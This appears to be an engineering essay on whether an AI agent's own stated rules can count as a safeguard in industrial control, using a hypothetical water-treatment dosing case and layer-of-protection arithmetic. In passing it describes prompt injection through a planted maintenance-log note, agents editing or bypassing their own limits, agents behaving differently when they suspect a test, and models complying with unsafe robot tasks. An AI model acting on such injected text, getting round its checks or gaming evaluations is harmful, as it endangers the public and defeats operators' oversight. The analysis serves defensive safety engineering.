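# Whether an AI system's own stated constraints can count as a safeguard in safety-critical control

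## Control networks, AI agents and where a constraint can be placed

Water works, power grids and chemical plants run on automatic control. Instruments measure the process, and computers compare the measurements with the operators' targets and adjust pumps, valves and breakers. Companies have begun to connect AI agents to these systems. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through other programs. The model is now usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Whoever deploys an agent usually gives it rules about what it must not do. Such a rule works only if the agent itself works, so it is doubtful that a safety engineer may count it as protection against the agent.

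Take a water works where an agent sets the dose of a treatment chemical. The chemical goes into a mixing tank that holds 100 cubic metres of water, and water passes through the tank at 10 cubic metres a minute. The concentration must never exceed 10 grams per cubic metre. Among the agent's instructions is the sentence "never exceed the limit". The case is hypothetical and its numbers are round, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. If the tank is well mixed, the concentration $C$ obeys a simple balance between what the pump adds and what the water carries away:

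$$V\frac{dC}{dt} = u - QC$$

Here $V$ is the volume of the tank, $Q$ the flow and $u$ the dose in grams a minute. Under a constant dose, the concentration approaches $u/Q$. A dose of 50 grams a minute therefore leads to 5 grams per cubic metre, the operators' target, and 100 grams a minute leads to exactly the limit. Every ten minutes ($V/Q$), the remaining gap to $u/Q$ shrinks to about 37% of its size.

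Suppose the agent reads a maintenance note that gives the flow as 30 cubic metres a minute, a figure that belongs to another tank. It triples the dose to 150 grams a minute to hold the concentration at 5, which it calculates is well inside the limit. In the real tank, the concentration rises towards 15 and passes the limit of 10 after about seven minutes. If the agent sets the dose every 15 minutes, the concentration reaches 12.8 by the time it next does so. The concentration exceeds the limit even though the agent has followed its instruction. The same dose could result from an instruction planted by an attacker, or from the agent disregarding the rule.

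Practice has not quite reached this point. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports that the three companies have announced agents for industrial plants that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions", though the companies want plant personnel to keep control of critical decisions. Timo Lindfors, who heads the network business of the IT supplier Advania, is more cautious. In the Finnish trade article *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, published by ETN, he says he knows of no plant network in Finland where AI makes changes without human approval, though this is only one supplier's knowledge of one country. He expects plants to loosen the limits gradually as things go well.

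### The control network

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, treats the control loop as the basic unit of OT. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the value the operators want, then calculates a correction and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. Operators watch the process and change set points through a screen called a human-machine interface.

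In the water works, the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, and the actuator is the dosing pump. The agent controls the pump only through the PLC. It writes an incorrect set point of 150 grams a minute, and the PLC accurately runs the pump at that rate. The sensors, PLC, pump and screens form the ordinary control system, which the standards call the basic process control system (BPCS).

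Some plants have a safety instrumented system (SIS) alongside the ordinary control system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers traditionally kept the two systems physically separate and unconnected, so that a failure in one could not damage the other. NIST notes that some newer designs let them communicate, and that SISs are typical of chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. A real water works might well have no SIS, but the one in the example has a small one, with a second concentration sensor and a valve that shuts the dosing line at 9 grams per cubic metre.

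Plants commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, whose levels run from 0 at the pipes to 5 at head office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out which uses of AI belong at which level. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published it with eight partner agencies, representing seven countries in all. The table adds the water works to the paper's list.

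| Level | What it holds | In the water works | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Flow and concentration sensors, dosing pump | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The PLC that drives the pump | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
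| 2, local supervisory | Supervisory control systems and operator screens | The screen where the set point appears | Predictive models that notice early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and stores of past readings | The archive of doses and concentrations | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Purchasing, billing, reporting | Agents and language models for business workflows; analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

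According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The agent in the example doesn't fit this pattern, because it writes to Level 2 whichever computer it runs on. NIST advises firewall rules that stop Level 4 devices from communicating directly with Levels 2, 1 and 0. With those rules in place, an agent on the office network could set the dose directly only if someone had opened a path through that boundary.

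The sentence "never exceed the limit" also makes the agent responsible for both control and safety. Choosing a dose is ordinary control, but keeping the concentration under a dangerous level is a safety task, which plants otherwise assign to separate equipment. CISA and its partners hold that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

### What the agent consists of

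An agent combines a language model with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 guide by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies. Surrounding software connects these parts, and following the agent through one turn is the easiest way to see how.

Every 15 minutes, the surrounding software assembles a text called the prompt. It contains the standing instructions (including "never exceed the limit"), the latest readings, notes the agent saved on earlier turns (its memory), and any documents it has fetched, such as the maintenance log. The model processes the prompt and produces text that includes a request, in a fixed format, to set the dose to 50 grams a minute. The software recognises the request, runs the matching tool (a small program that writes the set point),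 and adds the result to the next prompt.

The model never controls the pump directly, because ordinary code always stands between its output and the PLC and can refuse a request. According to Water Online's trade article *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges*, agents at water utilities are now governed in the layer that controls the model's access to the operational systems, which is this same code.

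The instruction, on the other hand, reaches the model as text in the same prompt as the maintenance note with the wrong flow. Developers can mark some text as ranking above other text, and ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a clear hierarchy, but this also relies on the model to respect the ranking. An attacker who can get a sentence into the maintenance log can get it into the prompt, which security researchers call prompt injection. Engineers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same readings can lead to different doses on different mornings.

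### Seven places for one rule

The rule against exceeding 10 grams per cubic metre could be put in at least seven places in this works. They differ in what interprets the rule, who can change it, and whether it still holds once the agent has gone wrong and requests 150 grams a minute.

The agent's own declaration is the weakest of them. If an operator asks whether the agent will respect the limit, and the agent writes that it will, no equipment acts on that reply. The reply can affect later doses only if the software copies it into memory and the model reads it again on a later turn. Even then, the model is also what interprets it, and the agent can replace it by writing something else. When the prompt contains the wrong flow, the dose is 150 even though the declaration is unchanged.

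A rule in the prompt is better placed in one respect, because the operators wrote it and can change it, and an auditor can read it. But the model still has to interpret it. It must connect "the limit" with 10 grams per cubic metre, that figure with a dose, and the dose with a flow. The wrong flow enters at the last step. The operators could improve the rule by writing "never set a dose above 100 grams a minute" instead. This removes most of the reasoning, and a misinformed agent might still recognise that 150 is more than 100. However, the safeguard would still depend on the agent making that comparison and following the rule, and ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents built on language models may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives.

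Developers can also train the model to follow the rule, by rewarding outputs that respect safety limits and penalising those that do not. This creates a tendency stored in the model's numerical weights. Nobody at the water works can read or edit it there, but the developer can, and a new version of the model may shift it without anyone at the works deciding on the change. Training can also produce a general caution about overdosing, but the limit of 10 grams is specific to this tank, so it has to come from the prompt unless someone trains a model specially for this works. A model trained to be cautious still approves the 150 grams when given a flow of 30, like everything else.

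The declaration, the prompt and the training are all **stated constraints**, meaning rules about what an AI agent must not do that take effect only through the agent's own reading, reasoning and choice. The word "stated" fits training a little awkwardly, since the trained rule may not be written down anywhere, but that rule also affects the pump only through the agent. Stated constraints can still be useful. If a tired operator types a request for 500 grams a minute, an agent that objects has prevented an overdose. In that case the operator made the mistake and the agent was working. It is harder to say how much protection the rule gives when the agent itself fails.

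#### The agent's own software

Suppose a programmer adds a line to the dosing tool that sends 100 whenever the requested dose is above 100. Because the rule is now code, it means the same thing on every run and the model does not interpret it. But the rule still belongs to the agent, since it runs inside the same software, and whether it counts as a stated constraint depends on whether the agent can edit or bypass it.

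Many agents can write files and run commands. An agent with write access to its own program could change the 100 to 200, and one that can reach the PLC over the network could bypass the dosing tool and send the set point directly. In either case, the limit in the code works only if the agent does not change or bypass it, so it is still a stated constraint. If the agent cannot edit the program and has no other route to the PLC, the limit holds whatever the model produces and is no longer a stated constraint. A faulty update could still break the limit and the rest of the agent's software at the same time, which matters for the tests that engineers apply before they count a protection in a risk calculation.

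In a scenario from the guide by ASD's ACSC, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies therefore recommend that organisations prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

The list of available actions can itself be the constraint. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes an experiment at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in which researchers built a replica of an industrial network, with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks, and trained an agent to defend it against intruders. The agent is a learned decision policy, not a language model. It receives six counts of network traffic per interval, and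 it can do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank process, or reset every machine in the supervisory and control parts of the network at once. None of these actions changes a set point, so the agent did not need an instruction to leave the set points alone. A reset can still briefly interrupt the process, and the researchers left operational safety to future work. Even with a short list of actions, someone has to work out how each one would affect the plant.

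#### Outside the agent

In runtime enforcement, a separate program checks each of the agent's commands before it reaches the PLC. This program divides the requested dose by the flow and refuses anything above 10. Its own code interprets the rule, and anyone with its passwords can change it, so the agent should not have them. The check still works when the agent fails, provided the program reads the flow meter itself. It then computes 150/10 = 15 and refuses the dose. If it instead uses the mistaken flow figure sent by the agent, it computes 150/30 = 5 and allows the dose.

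The checker could also be a second AI agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a secondary agent that validates new tasks against policy. This places the rule outside the first agent, but the rule is still a stated constraint on the second, which has to read the policy, reason about it and choose to refuse.

Constraints at all the places described so far act on what the agent sends, but the limit can also be exceeded when the agent sends nothing. Suppose the agent crashes while the dose is correctly set at 50 grams a minute, and the flow later drops to 4 cubic metres a minute. The PLC keeps the pump running at the last set point, and the concentration rises towards 12.5 grams per cubic metre. A program that only checks commands can't prevent this, because no bad command was sent. Obeying "never exceed the limit" therefore requires lowering the dose when the flow drops, as well as refusing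 bad commands.

The safety system covers this case because it responds to the concentration in the water. Its sensor measures the concentration, its logic compares the reading with the threshold of 9, and its valve shuts the dosing line, whether the cause was a wrong command, a missing command or a stuck pump. With the dose at 150 grams, it acts after about five minutes, roughly two minutes before the tank would reach the limit. Only an engineer with access to the safety controller can change the threshold. NIST advises plants to leave the physical key on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. If someone leaves the key in the programming position and the controller on a network that the agent can reach, the agent may be able to change the threshold too. The test of editing and bypassing therefore applies to the safety system as much as to the agent's own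 software.

Finally, the size of the pump can limit the dose. A pump that can deliver at most 100 grams a minute delivers 100 in response to the request for 150, and at a flow of 10 the concentration approaches 10 without exceeding it. Nothing interprets this limit, and changing it means buying and fitting another pump. The limit is similar to the relief valves, rupture discs and mechanical governors that NIST lists among the non-digital mechanisms that can keep a process within safe bounds when the digital system is corrupted. It would hold even if an intruder controlled every computer on the site.

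The small pump is also a blunt limit, and it depends on an assumption about the flow. At a flow of 4, the same pump can raise the concentration to 25 grams per cubic metre. At a true flow of 30, it can reach no more than 3.3, so the operators could not get the 5 they asked for even when they were right to ask. If the chemical is a disinfectant, too little of it is also hazardous. A prompt can state a limit of "10 grams per cubic metre at any flow" in one sentence, but the pump's size cannot set such a limit. That flexibility is a large part of why people want to put rules in prompts.

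### Constraints, predictions and reports

"The agent never exceeds the limit" can mean that the agent must not exceed it (a constraint), that it will not (a prediction), or that it has not so far (a report). Operators, suppliers and agents themselves easily switch between these meanings, and each needs a different kind of support.

One can ask whether a constraint is in force, what it covers and what happens to a command that breaks it, but not whether it is true or false. A prediction can turn out wrong, and a useful one comes with a probability and the conditions under which it was measured. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, which complicates that measurement. A report is a claim about the past that can be checked against the plant's records. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare an agent's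 reports with the system logs, and denying agents write access to those logs.

In the water works, the agent might have kept the concentration under 10 for a year with no rule in its prompt, simply because the operators always asked for 5. A report that it stayed under 10 would be true and would give some ground for a prediction, but there was never a constraint. The rule might also have been in the prompt all year while the agent broke it every week. If a customer asks how likely an overdose is and the supplier answers "we have instructed the agent never to exceed the limit", the supplier has stated a constraint without giving the prediction the customer asked for.

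The official advice also mixes different kinds of constraint. Under the heading of guardrails and constraints, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. They also recommend deny lists and safety policies at the interface through which an agent sends its commands, and "declarative safety contracts" with constraints "that agents cannot override". They do not rank these measures or explain how they relate. A do-not-do rule in a prompt is a stated constraint, while a policy at the interface is code outside the model. The safety contract is harder to classify. "Declarative" suggests a written specification, which an agent can ignore unless a mechanism enforces it, and the agencies do not name one.

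An operator can reasonably follow both recommendations, but they require different work. An operator who has typed "never exceed the limit" into the agent's prompt has written a do-not-do rule but has not yet built anything that the agent cannot override.

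## What safety engineering requires of a safeguard

Process safety engineers use the word "safeguard" broadly. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines it as any device, system or action that interrupts the chain of events after an initiating event (the failure or error that starts the path towards harm) or that mitigates the consequences. By this definition, the sentence "never exceed the limit" is a safeguard if it ever stops an overdose, and so is an operator who happens to walk past the tank and notice a smell.

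Engineers count only independent protection layers (IPLs) in a risk calculation. AIChE defines an IPL as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario from reaching its undesired consequence, independently of the initiating event and of every other layer in that scenario. Only some safeguards meet this definition. A plant can keep the others, and usually should, because they may well prevent accidents, but it has to reach its safety target without counting them.

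The same safeguard can be an independent protection layer (IPL) in one scenario and not in another, according to Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from a safety consultancy. If an operator opens the wrong valve and the plant relies on the same operator to notice and close it, that response gets no credit. If a pump failure causes the same upset, the response may get full credit, even though the operator, the valve and the procedure are unchanged.

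### Four tests and three devices

Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reprinted a draft annex to IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for safety instrumented systems. The annex lists the tests that a safeguard must pass to become an IPL:

- It is specific, meaning that its designers intended it solely to prevent or mitigate one hazardous event.
- It is independent of the other layers and, as AIChE's definition adds, of the initiating event.
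- It is dependable. It works at least 90% of the time and cuts the risk at least tenfold, and its design allows for systematic faults as well as random breakdowns.
- It is auditable, so the plant can test it regularly and confirm that it still works.

Primatech gives a longer list of seven attributes, taken from AIChE's safety centre. It includes access security, which prevents unauthorised changes, and management of change, which requires a formal review before anyone modifies the layer.

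The annex also contains a worked example with a relief valve, an alarm and a control loop. A steam-heated reactor makes a polymer in batches, and a plastic column connects it to a condenser that needs cooling water. If the cooling water fails, the pressure rises, and the column can burst and release flammable vapour.

The relief valve passes the tests most easily. Its only function is to release pressure, and its spring lets it open without a signal from the control system. The plant removes and tests it every year and has found no blockage in 15 years. The annex gives it a screening value of 0.01 for probability of failure on demand (PFD), which means it should fail to open one time in a hundred. AIChE's *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, a chapter of the method's handbook, reports published PFDs for relief valves from 0.1 down to 0.00001.

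Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, argues that a safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) must include everything on the path from detecting the problem to stopping it. For a relief valve, that includes any isolating valves in the pipes on either side. Leaving one of those closed for a week each year adds about 0.02 to the PFD, twice the relief valve's own figure.

The alarm sounds when the flow of cooling water is low, and an operator then shuts off the steam. The alarm is specific enough, and the plant has wired it to a different controller from the one that regulates the reactor's temperature. Its dependability is harder to establish because it does nothing without the operator. Dowell says an independent protection layer (IPL) must "Detect, Decide, Deflect", and an alarm only detects. He complains that safety studies still list such safeguards by the alarm's tag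 number alone, which omits the person who has to act on it. An audit has to cover the operators on every shift, their holiday replacements, and the valve they are supposed to turn. He suggests checking, for example, whether a tree branch has grown through the valve's wheel. Purdue University's training slides, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, also call for about 20 minutes between the alarm and the hazardous condition. The annex gives operator response to an alarm a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, but for human performance under stress it gives 0.5 to 1.

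The control loop adjusts the steam according to the reactor's temperature and shuts it off when the reactor gets too hot. Strictly, it fails the specificity test because its main job is to heat the reactor. The annex still counts it as a safeguard because shutting off the steam is enough to prevent the high pressure. Staff have never seen a failure that would disable the loop, but the annex allows no probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1 for it. Whether the loop is independent depends on what went wrong. It can still shut off the steam if the cooling water fails, but if the loop itself fails and sends too much steam, that same failure removes the protection.

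### How the numbers combine

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) turns these judgements into a frequency. Companies developed it in the 1990s as a quick method that uses cautious, order-of-magnitude estimates. The analyst takes one initiating event and one consequence, estimates how often the event occurs, and multiplies by the PFD of each layer:

$$f_{\text{harm}} = f_{\text{init}} \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \dots \times \text{PFD}_n$$

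In the reactor example, the plant had lost cooling water once in 15 years, and the team cautiously assumed once in ten, or 0.1 a year. The team multiplied this by 0.1 each for the control loop and the alarm, 0.01 for the relief valve, and 0.1 each for precautions against ignition sources and against people entering the area. The result was one event in ten million years ($10^{-7}$ a year). The team then repeated the calculation for a failure of the steam control loop, which it also expected once in ten years. Because the loop could not count as a layer of protection against its own failure, the result was $10^{-6}$ a year, ten times higher with the same equipment.

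Strictly, each factor should be the probability that a layer fails *given* that the initiating event has occurred and the earlier layers have failed. Engineers rarely know those conditional probabilities. They know how often a valve or a sensor fails in ordinary tests, and they can use that figure instead only if the layer fails independently of the initiating event and the earlier layers. IEC (2003), the first edition of the standard, calls failures dependent when multiplying their separate probabilities does not give the probability that they occur together.

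The formula also assumes that demands on the protection are rare. If a safety system has to act more than about once a year, the IEC considers it normally appropriate to judge the system by its rate of dangerous failures per hour, because harm cannot occur more often than the system fails.

The company compares the calculated frequency with a target. Purdue University's slides use one event in 10,000 years (0.0001 a year) for a severe injury and one in 100,000 years for a single death, though each company sets its own targets. If the calculated frequency is ten times the target, the plant still needs to reduce the risk tenfold.

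### Safety integrity levels

When the missing reduction has to come from a safety instrumented system (SIS), engineers specify how good the safety function must be by its safety integrity level (SIL). IEC sets these ranges:

| Level | PFD, for functions that act on demand | Risk reduction (1/PFD) | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions that act continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
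| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The IEC tells companies to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because that level is so hard to achieve and maintain. Dowell, a consultant, judges from his firm's experience that very few existing SIL 2 and SIL 3 functions give more than SIL 1 protection, because the calculations leave out human errors such as leaving a bypass switched on. He gives no survey to support this, but it is a reason not to trust a PFD merely because the equipment is separate.

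### The ordinary control system under IEC 61511

IEC defines the ordinary control system as one that responds to signals from the process, from operators or from other programmable systems and makes the process run as desired, but does not perform any function with a claimed SIL. An agent that chooses chemical doses fits this definition well, although IEC wrote it in 2003 without language models in mind. If the agent is part of the ordinary control system, several restrictions apply to it.

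The best known is a cap on the risk reduction that can be credited to a control system not built to the standard when it serves as a protection layer. The risk reduction factor must be below 10 in the 2003 edition (clause 9.4.2), but can be up to and including 10 in the 2016 edition (clause 9.3.2). Ed Marszal, head of the safety consultancy Kenexis, has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, and he reads out and explains the 2016 text on the company's podcast. The clause has a note reminding analysts that the control system may itself have caused the problem.

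Under clause 9.3.4 of the 2016 edition, the analyst may count at most two layers that run through the control system, and only one if the control system is itself the initiating source. Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes, which can burst if the flow drops. The control system may have both a high-temperature alarm and an automatic function that turns the burner down, but if the initiating source is a failure of the flow control loop, the analyst can't count both. Marszal adds that the automatic function would probably fail anyway, because it reads the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

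The limit of two functions per scenario in the control system is a compromise, because pure independence would allow only one and the committee thought this too restrictive. Marszal uses fault-tree analysis, a more detailed method that models shared components explicitly, to justify allowing two. Two layers that share only the central processor, with separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves, can reduce risk by a combined factor of 100. A third layer cannot raise this to 1,000, because the shared processor fails too often.

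Clause 9.3.5 also requires each layer to be separate enough from the initiating source, and from the other layer, to deliver the risk reduction the company claims for it. A backup controller on hot standby does not qualify, because it shares firmware, diagnostics and switching mechanisms with the main controller and takes over only if something detects that the main one has failed.

Clause 8.2.2 restricts the other part of the calculation, the frequency of the initiating event. Analysts may not assume that the ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than $10^{-5}$ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. This rate is also the boundary of SIL 1 in the table's last column. As Marszal explains in Kenexis's episode on the clause, anyone who assumes a lower rate is in effect claiming to have a SIL 1 control system, and has to design, maintain and test it as one. By this reasoning,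 a supplier that claims its agent causes an overdose only once a century ($1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ an hour) is making a SIL 1 claim.

Engineers complain about this floor in nearly every study, and Marszal concedes that the complaint has merit. At that rate, a plant with 100 control loops would have about ten failures a year, which is more than most plants have. He defends the figure partly because people can alter ordinary controls without a formal review, for instance by switching a loop to manual. The same reason applies to an agent's prompt, which is at least as easy to alter.

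Finally, clause 9.4 (9.5 in 2003) requires an assessment of common-cause failures, in which one cause disables two or more things that the calculation treats as failing separately. The assessment covers the layers and the links between them and the control system, and it must consider independence, diversity and physical separation. One of IEC's examples is a deposit that plugs both a relief valve and the SIS sensors.

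### The water works in numbers

All the figures for the water works are assumptions. Suppose that once a year the agent sets a dose that would cause an overdose. The SIS that shuts the dosing line has a PFD of 0.01, and an alarm with operator response has a PFD of 0.1.

The alarm needs some help to deserve that figure. When the agent requests 150 grams a minute, the mixing tank passes the limit of 10 in about seven minutes, which is well short of the 20 that Purdue University's slides ask for. So suppose that the water then spends two hours in a storage tank, and that the harm to prevent is overdosed water entering the mains. The alarm has its own sensor at the storage tank and its own wiring to the control room, and the operator closes the outlet by hand. Then:

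$$1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001 \text{ a year}$$

Overdosed water enters the mains about once in 1,000 years. If the water could injure someone severely, and the works uses the target of 0.0001 a year, the frequency must fall by another factor of ten. The works could replace the SIS with one that has a PFD of 0.001, or it could treat the agent's own instruction as a third layer with a PFD of 0.1, the usual figure for a control loop. Counting the instruction costs nothing and brings the frequency to 0.0001 a year on paper.

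Clause 9.3.4 alone does not rule out counting the agent's stated constraint as a safeguard. Because the agent is the initiating source, one more layer in the control system may count. The alarm is wired separately, so it does not take that place, though it would if it ran through the PLC and the operators' screens. The difficulty is with clause 9.3.5, because the same model would both order the overdose and apply the rule against it. It is debatable whether engineers should insist on separation here, but the effect of shared failures on the result is simple to calculate.

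### When one failure does both

How often the rule fails depends on what causes the overdose. If a slip adds a zero and turns a dose of 50 into 500, the model may well catch the error when it compares the dose with the limit, so a PFD of 0.1 for the rule is conceivable. But if the agent triples the dose because it relies on the wrong flow from the maintenance note, it uses the same wrong flow to check the dose against the limit, so the overdose looks safe and the rule fails every time.

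Let $c$ be the share of overdose-causing failures that also disable the rule, and let $p$ be the rule's PFD in all other cases. Its real PFD is then

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{real}} = c \times 1 + (1 - c) \times p$$

With $p = 0.1$, and with the SIS and the alarm unchanged, the results are:

| Share of failures that also disable the rule | Real PFD of the rule | Overdosed water enters the mains, times a year |
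|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| One tenth | 0.19 | 0.00019 |
| Half | 0.55 | 0.00055 |
| All | 1 | 0.001 |

If half of the failures do both, the rule cuts the risk by a factor of 1.8 instead of the 10 assumed in the calculation, and the true frequency is five and a half times the target. If all of them do, the rule does not reduce the risk at all. Even a rule that never failed for any other reason would cut the risk by a factor of 10 only if at most one tenth of the failures did both.

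The result therefore depends mostly on $c$, which is also harder to measure. A supplier could honestly measure $p$ by giving the agent accurate readings, asking it a thousand times for 500 grams and counting how often it complies. This test would not measure $c$, because the agent would have the correct flow throughout.

The same arithmetic applies to hardware. The SIS and alarm sensors sit in the same treated water, and the same deposit could foul both. If a tenth of SIS failures also disabled the alarm, the alarm's PFD when the SIS has failed would be 0.19 instead of 0.1. The frequency without the agent's rule would then be 0.0019 a year, nearly double the original figure. The works can reduce this overlap by using two kinds of sensor or cleaning the sensors at different times.

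### Counting the rule twice

The calculation can be wrong even if the rule is good and completely independent. Chambers explains that the initiating frequency in a LOPA should be the frequency without any risk reduction measures in place. The obvious source for the figure of one overdose a year is a trial of the agent as the works intends to run it, with "never exceed the limit" in its prompt, but that figure would already include any effect of the rule.

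Suppose the rule really does stop nine overdoses out of ten. Without it, the agent would cause ten a year, and with it, one. The analyst can start from ten and count the rule as a layer, or start from one and leave it out:

$$10 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

$$1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

Both are arithmetically consistent. Starting from one and also counting the rule gives 0.0001, a tenth of the correct figure, because the trial's count already left out the nine overdoses the rule prevented. To avoid counting the rule twice, the works could run a second trial in simulation without it. Dividing the rate with the rule by the rate without it would give the rule's real PFD, including common causes, but only for the kinds of failure the simulation contained.

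According to Purdue University's slides, an IPL acts after the initiating event has occurred and does nothing to prevent it. The slides also exclude staff training and preventive maintenance as IPLs, presumably because they make mistakes and breakdowns rarer. A rule in a prompt has much the same role when the mistakes are the agent's own. The works still benefits from the rule, since fewer overdoses mean a lower initiating frequency, but only down to the floor in clause 8.2.2. At that floor of one overdose in 11 years, the SIS and the alarm would bring the frequency to about 0.00009 a year, which just meets the target without counting the rule as a layer.

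The works would need evidence for such a rate, however. Engineers can draw on decades of experience with ordinary control loops, but they have no such experience with a new agent. A year without an overdose would be weak evidence, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with a true rate of three a year. If the rate is constant, it takes about 34 years without an overdose to support a claim of one overdose in 11 years at the same confidence. Any change to the model or the prompt may also change the rate.

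## The argument against counting an agent's own constraint, and the replies

The water works could still hope to count the agent's rule as a third layer beside the SIS and the alarm, provided it counts the rule only once. The case against doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

- Engineers count a protection for the cases in which the thing it guards against has already failed.
- A stated constraint takes effect only through the agent's own reading, reasoning and choice.
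- The failures that make an agent send a harmful command tend to impair the same reading, reasoning or choice.
- So the rule's PFD, given such a failure, is unknown and may be close to 1.

The premise about failed cases comes from LOPA, where each layer acts after the initiating event. Primatech gives the example of a plant that loses a utility, such as electric power, and gives no credit to a protection that depends on that utility. In the water works, the model corresponds to that utility. A stated constraint works through the agent by definition, but the claim about shared impairment is empirical, and most of the dispute is about it.

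Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, which draws on agents already running on equipment at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray source. They advise treating an agent that controls instruments as a "fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". They write that prompts can describe constraints, but the model may misinterpret or misapply them, so the limits belong in firmware or control software.

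The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) bases its conclusion on when a safety claim can first be verified. Some claims need only the instructions and policies, others need current sensor data, and others need continuous checking while the equipment moves. The concentration in the tank depends on the current flow, so nobody can verify from the prompt alone that it will stay within the limit.

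Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning about shared failures to techniques for making AI models safe. They compare seven techniques, most of which train or adjust the model itself, against seven conditions under which the techniques might fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many, but not all, of these conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns catastrophic risk from very capable systems, so it gives no figure for a dosing agent.

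### Four overdoses

Whether a failure really impairs the rule depends on the failure, and sometimes on how the operators worded the rule.

Suppose the supplier replaces the dosing tool, and the new one takes doses in kilograms per hour. The agent sends 50, meaning grams a minute, and the pump delivers 833 grams a minute. The concentration passes 10 grams per cubic metre in about 40 seconds. The rule "Never exceed 10 grams per cubic metre" doesn't prevent this, because the agent calculates a concentration of 5, and neither does "Never set a dose above 100", because the agent sends 50. If the unit of the flow meter changes instead, from cubic metres a minute to litres a second, the agent reads a flow of 167 and deliberately orders 833 grams a minute. It still calculates a concentration of 5, so the concentration rule doesn't stop it, but the limit of 100 would if the agent made the comparison.

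A stuck sensor is a less clear-cut case. Suppose the concentration sensor sticks at 4 when the target is 5, and the agent raises the dose by a quarter each turn, from 50 to 62.5, 78, 98 and then 122. An agent that applies the rule to the sensor reading sees 4 and continues. An agent that calculates the concentration by dividing the dose by the flow gets 12.2, and may well stop to investigate the mismatch. Both are reasonable ways to follow the rule, and the operators who wrote it have not specified which one the model uses.

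An attacker can plant an instruction that targets the rule itself, for example by writing in the maintenance log that the limit is 20 during this week's flushing. The agent might ignore a clumsy note, but then the attacker can write a better one. Faulty sensors do not adapt in this way, so a failure rate measured on accidents is little help in predicting how often attacks will succeed.

Finally, the agent might conclude that it is in a simulation, perhaps because its readings look suspiciously round. It reads the flow correctly, calculates that 150 grams will produce a concentration of 15, and sends the command because it believes there is no real water. Its perception and arithmetic are correct, but its choice is wrong. Suspecting a test can also cause trouble when the agent keeps the rule. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may adjust their behaviour to do well in an evaluation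 even when none is taking place. If an agent keeps the rule because it suspects it is being tested, its test result will be too good.

### Evidence from robot control

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested how well a model's trained caution carries over from talking to acting. They gave the same seven recent models the same five unsafe tasks through different interfaces. The tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 19% of the time when steering a simulated robot arm from camera images. Six of the models then controlled a real arm in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

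Many of the transcripts fit the claim about shared impairment. Two models described a baby doll as "a white bag-like object" or a bag of pink food, and a model that does not recognize the doll has no reason to refuse to stab it. Models complied in 174 burner runs and did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models raise those hazards in text. Claude Fable 5.1 read both the bleach and the ammonia label in 21 of 22 trials and still attempted to pour in 18 of those 21.

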